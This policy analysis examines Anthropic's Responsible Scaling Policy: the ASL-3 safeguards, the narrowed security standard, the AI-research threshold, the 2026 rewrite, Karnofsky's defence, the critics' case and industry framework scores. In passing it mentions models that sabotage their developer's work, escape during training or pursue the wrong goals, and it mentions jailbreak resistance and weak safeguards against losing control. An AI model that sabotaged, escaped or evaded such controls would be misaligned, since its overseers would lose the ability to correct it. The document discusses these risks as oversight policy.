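Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy, thinks it had this effect. Resisting jailbreaks took work from many departments with different priorities, and a public goal backed by leadership got them to cooperate. He believes the company would not have achieved the same level of protection without it. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, so he doesn't seem to be exaggerating the policy's success.

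The next level, ASL-4, was much less developed. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define it by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4, because it thought thresholds did not naturally come in separate levels. Version 2.2 described the next weapons threshold as substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme, but Anthropic promised only more information about the safeguards in a future update. It said it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4. If it had been unable to rule this out, the default would have required safeguards that nobody had specified.

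Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, about a week before the release. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with lasting access to the weights or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky has also said that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the company changed the standard because it was wrong and how far because it was too hard to meet.

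### When ruling out became subjective

The policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Version 2.2 included a shortcut for ruling this out. If a model could not yet do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, it could not do the researcher's whole job. By early 2026 the shortcut was no longer much use, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, lay mostly above that range.

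On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like." It did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

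One could see this as the default working as intended. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. The sabotage report was a partial substitute for that case. But one could also say that Anthropic avoided the default, because it had promised to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it had strong evidence to the contrary, and then accepted a partly subjective judgement as strong evidence.

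The choice made little practical difference at this threshold because the consequences were mild. They would have been much more severe at the next threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic would then have needed security that could stop theft by hostile states.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later, on 24 February. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

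The *zone of ambiguity* mattered most for unverifiable systems. The company's models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the same problem.

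Anthropic had planned to use the evidence that a model had reached one of its thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act too. In practice it could report only that it had failed to rule out a danger, which was a weak argument for new rules.

A developer's internal default shifts the burden of proof only inside the company. For example, a developer might add safeguards whenever the chance that its model is dangerous exceeds 1 percent, while the government acts only when the chance exceeds 50 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, the developer restricts itself, but the government doesn't restrict anyone else. This imbalance lasts longer when the range of ambiguous risk is wider.

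The second reason was political. According to Anthropic, governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says protecting weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the point of the policy.

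GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against weapons. It also said it would publish safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It recommended that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic still thinks the burden of proof should rest on developers, but it will not promise to carry that burden if its competitors do not.

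It did keep two commitments to delay development or deployment. One applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

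Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Under version 2.2, a lack of evidence about the model led to restrictions, but under version 3.0 the company has no duty to delay when it lacks evidence about competitors.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, which was true under any version. A more useful change later that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's page of updates.

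### Whether one company should stop alone

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has given the most detailed defence of it. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in the outcome. But part of his account is uncomfortable for the company.

He says he felt enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models had not reached the next capability thresholds and that its safeguards were on track. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause that would have badly damaged the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting it.

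Attaching a more severe consequence to a finding of danger can make the default emptier, as long as developers judge their own models. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer $5 billion, with most of the harm falling on other people. If a finding of danger requires $50 million worth of filters, the developer gains by making that finding whenever the filters would lower the chance of disaster by more than 1 percentage point. If it requires a year's pause that costs $10 billion, the developer loses money by admitting the danger even when disaster is otherwise certain.

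Karnofsky concludes that the company should not commit itself to such consequences. One could equally conclude that someone else should judge the models, since a certifier with no stake in the release would not lose $10 billion by finding a danger. A company may report more honestly when its reports have no consequences, but a report that a model is dangerous protects people only if someone acts on it.

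He also argues that a pause by one company would probably not make the world safer, because some competitors are close behind and would take advantage of it. Because of the zone of ambiguity, the company could not prove that the danger was real, so it would look alarmist, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a company is more credible in calling for a general slowdown when it is leading the race. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but doubts that anyone can define that situation well enough in advance.

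Whether he is right depends partly on where the company's customers would go. Suppose three developers have equal shares of the market. The careful one adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophe, and each of the others adds 2, for a total of about 5. If the careful developer withdraws its models and all its customers move to the others, the total rises to about 6. If none of them move, it falls to 4. Withdrawal raises the total only if more than half the customers move, because the careful developer's models are half as risky as the others.

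This calculation applies to misuse by customers. If the danger is that a model sabotages its own developer or escapes during training, a pause removes that danger from the paused work without sending customers to a competitor. Competitors might still speed up in response, but the case for a developer pausing on its own is stronger than it is for misuse.

Events since February 2026 give Karnofsky's argument mixed support. He did not expect a policy like this one to make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI has since given up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, so companies are evidently willing to stop some work without waiting for everyone else. But OpenAI had found faults in its model, and six weeks is a short delay. Neither company gave up a release solely because a test was inconclusive, so his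 prediction still holds for the cases this default is meant for.

The political argument has weakened more. By the end of November both companies were proposing mandatory rules, and experts advising California's governor had recommended independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. None of these measures was law yet, but a company that paused in late 2026 would have found more officials willing to listen than one that paused in February.

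### The critics' case

Many people who had followed Anthropic's policy thought the company had broken its word. One critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Others say people chose jobs partly because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of people relying on the policy in this way, and that he always expected it to change a lot. He also points out that METR's original proposal allowed companies to continue if less careful competitors pushed ahead.

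Both sides can cite version 2.2 of the policy, which committed Anthropic to restricting models but included an exception. To use the exception, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the government to act. It rewrote the policy instead. Karnofsky feared that using the exception would alarm nobody and would show other companies that they could drop their commitments without consequences.

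Part of the old condition survives in version 3.0. If Anthropic concludes that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its competitors would do so anyway, it has to report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report, but the company would not have to stop.

The critics' most serious charge is that Anthropic removed the default just as it began to constrain the company. Karnofsky had been pushing for a change since February 2025, a year before it took effect, so he was not simply reacting to the difficulty of assessing Claude Opus 4.6. But it also means one of the policy's main designers wanted to loosen it before the company had applied ASL-3 to any model. By the time of the rewrite, he says, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next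 thresholds within two years.

A hard case arose in October 2026, when METR's investigation could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed the AI research threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could hardly have claimed to have ruled this out, so it would have had to protect its weights against hostile states, restrict its models, or use the exception and publicly admit what it was doing.

Critics also object that Anthropic acted as if it could only wait for political support, when as one of the leading developers it could have told the public that a general pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave safety to the companies, and sees the new reports and outside reviews as a way to prepare for regulation.

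The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence against the charge that the whole policy was empty. Anthropic built them for a danger it had not proved, and after nine months without a clear answer it was still using them. Anthropic itself judges the burden on its operations to be reasonable, but it had expected the security standard alone to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

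The default therefore had real force only as long as Anthropic was willing to accept the consequences. It did constrain the company at ASL-3, as Karnofsky argues. When following it would probably have meant a long pause, Anthropic changed the rule, so the critics are right about the higher thresholds.

### How common the weaknesses are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

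These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers work for SaferAI, a group that helped develop the standard they used, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They finished the study in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. Still, their findings help show how often defaults could become empty in the ways Anthropic's case suggests.

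At most companies, the people who judge a model's danger work for the organisation that wants to sell it. Stelling and colleagues found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Anthropic was the only company to describe a senior risk officer in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who at least report through a different part of the company.

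A company can also keep its default and move the threshold. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders could see that it had narrowed its security standard. Without such a log, they may not notice a change like this. Small changes also add up. A company that revises its policy 12 times and accepts 10 percent more risk each time ends up accepting more than three times the original risk.

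Several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors', which can have the same result without any revision. As the least careful company takes more risk, the others can take more too. Vague thresholds make this harder to detect. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

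A company may respond to a presumed danger by doing something it would have done anyway. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. When a test is later inconclusive, a company can present whatever it has already built as the required response. Preparing safeguards early is sensible, and Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4. But the safeguards have to meet a standard that the company wrote down before it knew what it could build.

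A requirement can also be too demanding. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against losing control of an AI system were especially underdeveloped, and that companies mostly described research they would like to do. If a rule requires a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, the company has to stop or change the rule, and Anthropic's record suggests that it will likely change the rule. A regulator can require a long stop more credibly than a company can promise one, because the regulator can impose the same rule on competitors.

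Finally, there may be nobody to enforce the default. Many companies write that they "may consider" pausing, or will do so "as appropriate", so they can carry on without breaking a promise. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine could even make the frameworks vaguer, because it is hard to prove that a company has violated a vague commitment.

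### A test for emptiness

To find out whether a default is empty, a reviewer can ask two questions. Which decision would have gone otherwise without it? And who could have compelled the developer to make the decision it made? The answers differ greatly between a banking rule and the voluntary policies of AI companies:

| Use of a default | Decision that changed | Outsider who could compel it |
|---|---|---|
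| Bank with too few share prices and no accepted stress scenario | Holds capital for the largest possible loss | Banking supervisor |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Probably built stronger safeguards sooner | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Published a sabotage report, with no known effect on the release | None |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Stopped some internal work | None |

The test asks whether a default changes what a developer does and whether anyone can enforce it, and a default can pass one part and fail the other. Anthropic changed what it did for Claude Opus 4 although nobody could have forced it to. Conversely, a state could compel a developer to publish a risk assessment that has no effect on its decision to release the model.

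It is hard to know what the developer would have done without the default, because it can always claim afterwards that it held back. A regulator could have the developer write down its plans before the tests begin. For Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, the developer would state what it will do if the model passes, if it fails, and if the result is inconclusive. If it plans to sell Heron to everyone with the same filters whether the model passes or the result is inconclusive, the regulator knows before testing that the default is empty.

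A developer could cheat by inventing a reckless plan for what it would do if Heron passed, such as selling it with no filters, so that its real plan looks cautious by comparison. The regulator should therefore compare the plans with the developer's earlier releases. If the company has sold its last five models with filters, filters on Heron do not count as a response to uncertainty.

To check who can enforce the default, the reviewer should look for a named office with the legal power to stop the release and a deadline for using that power. If only the developer's chief executive can enforce the default, the company may still keep its promise. But legislators should not treat that promise as a substitute for a law, because the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive.
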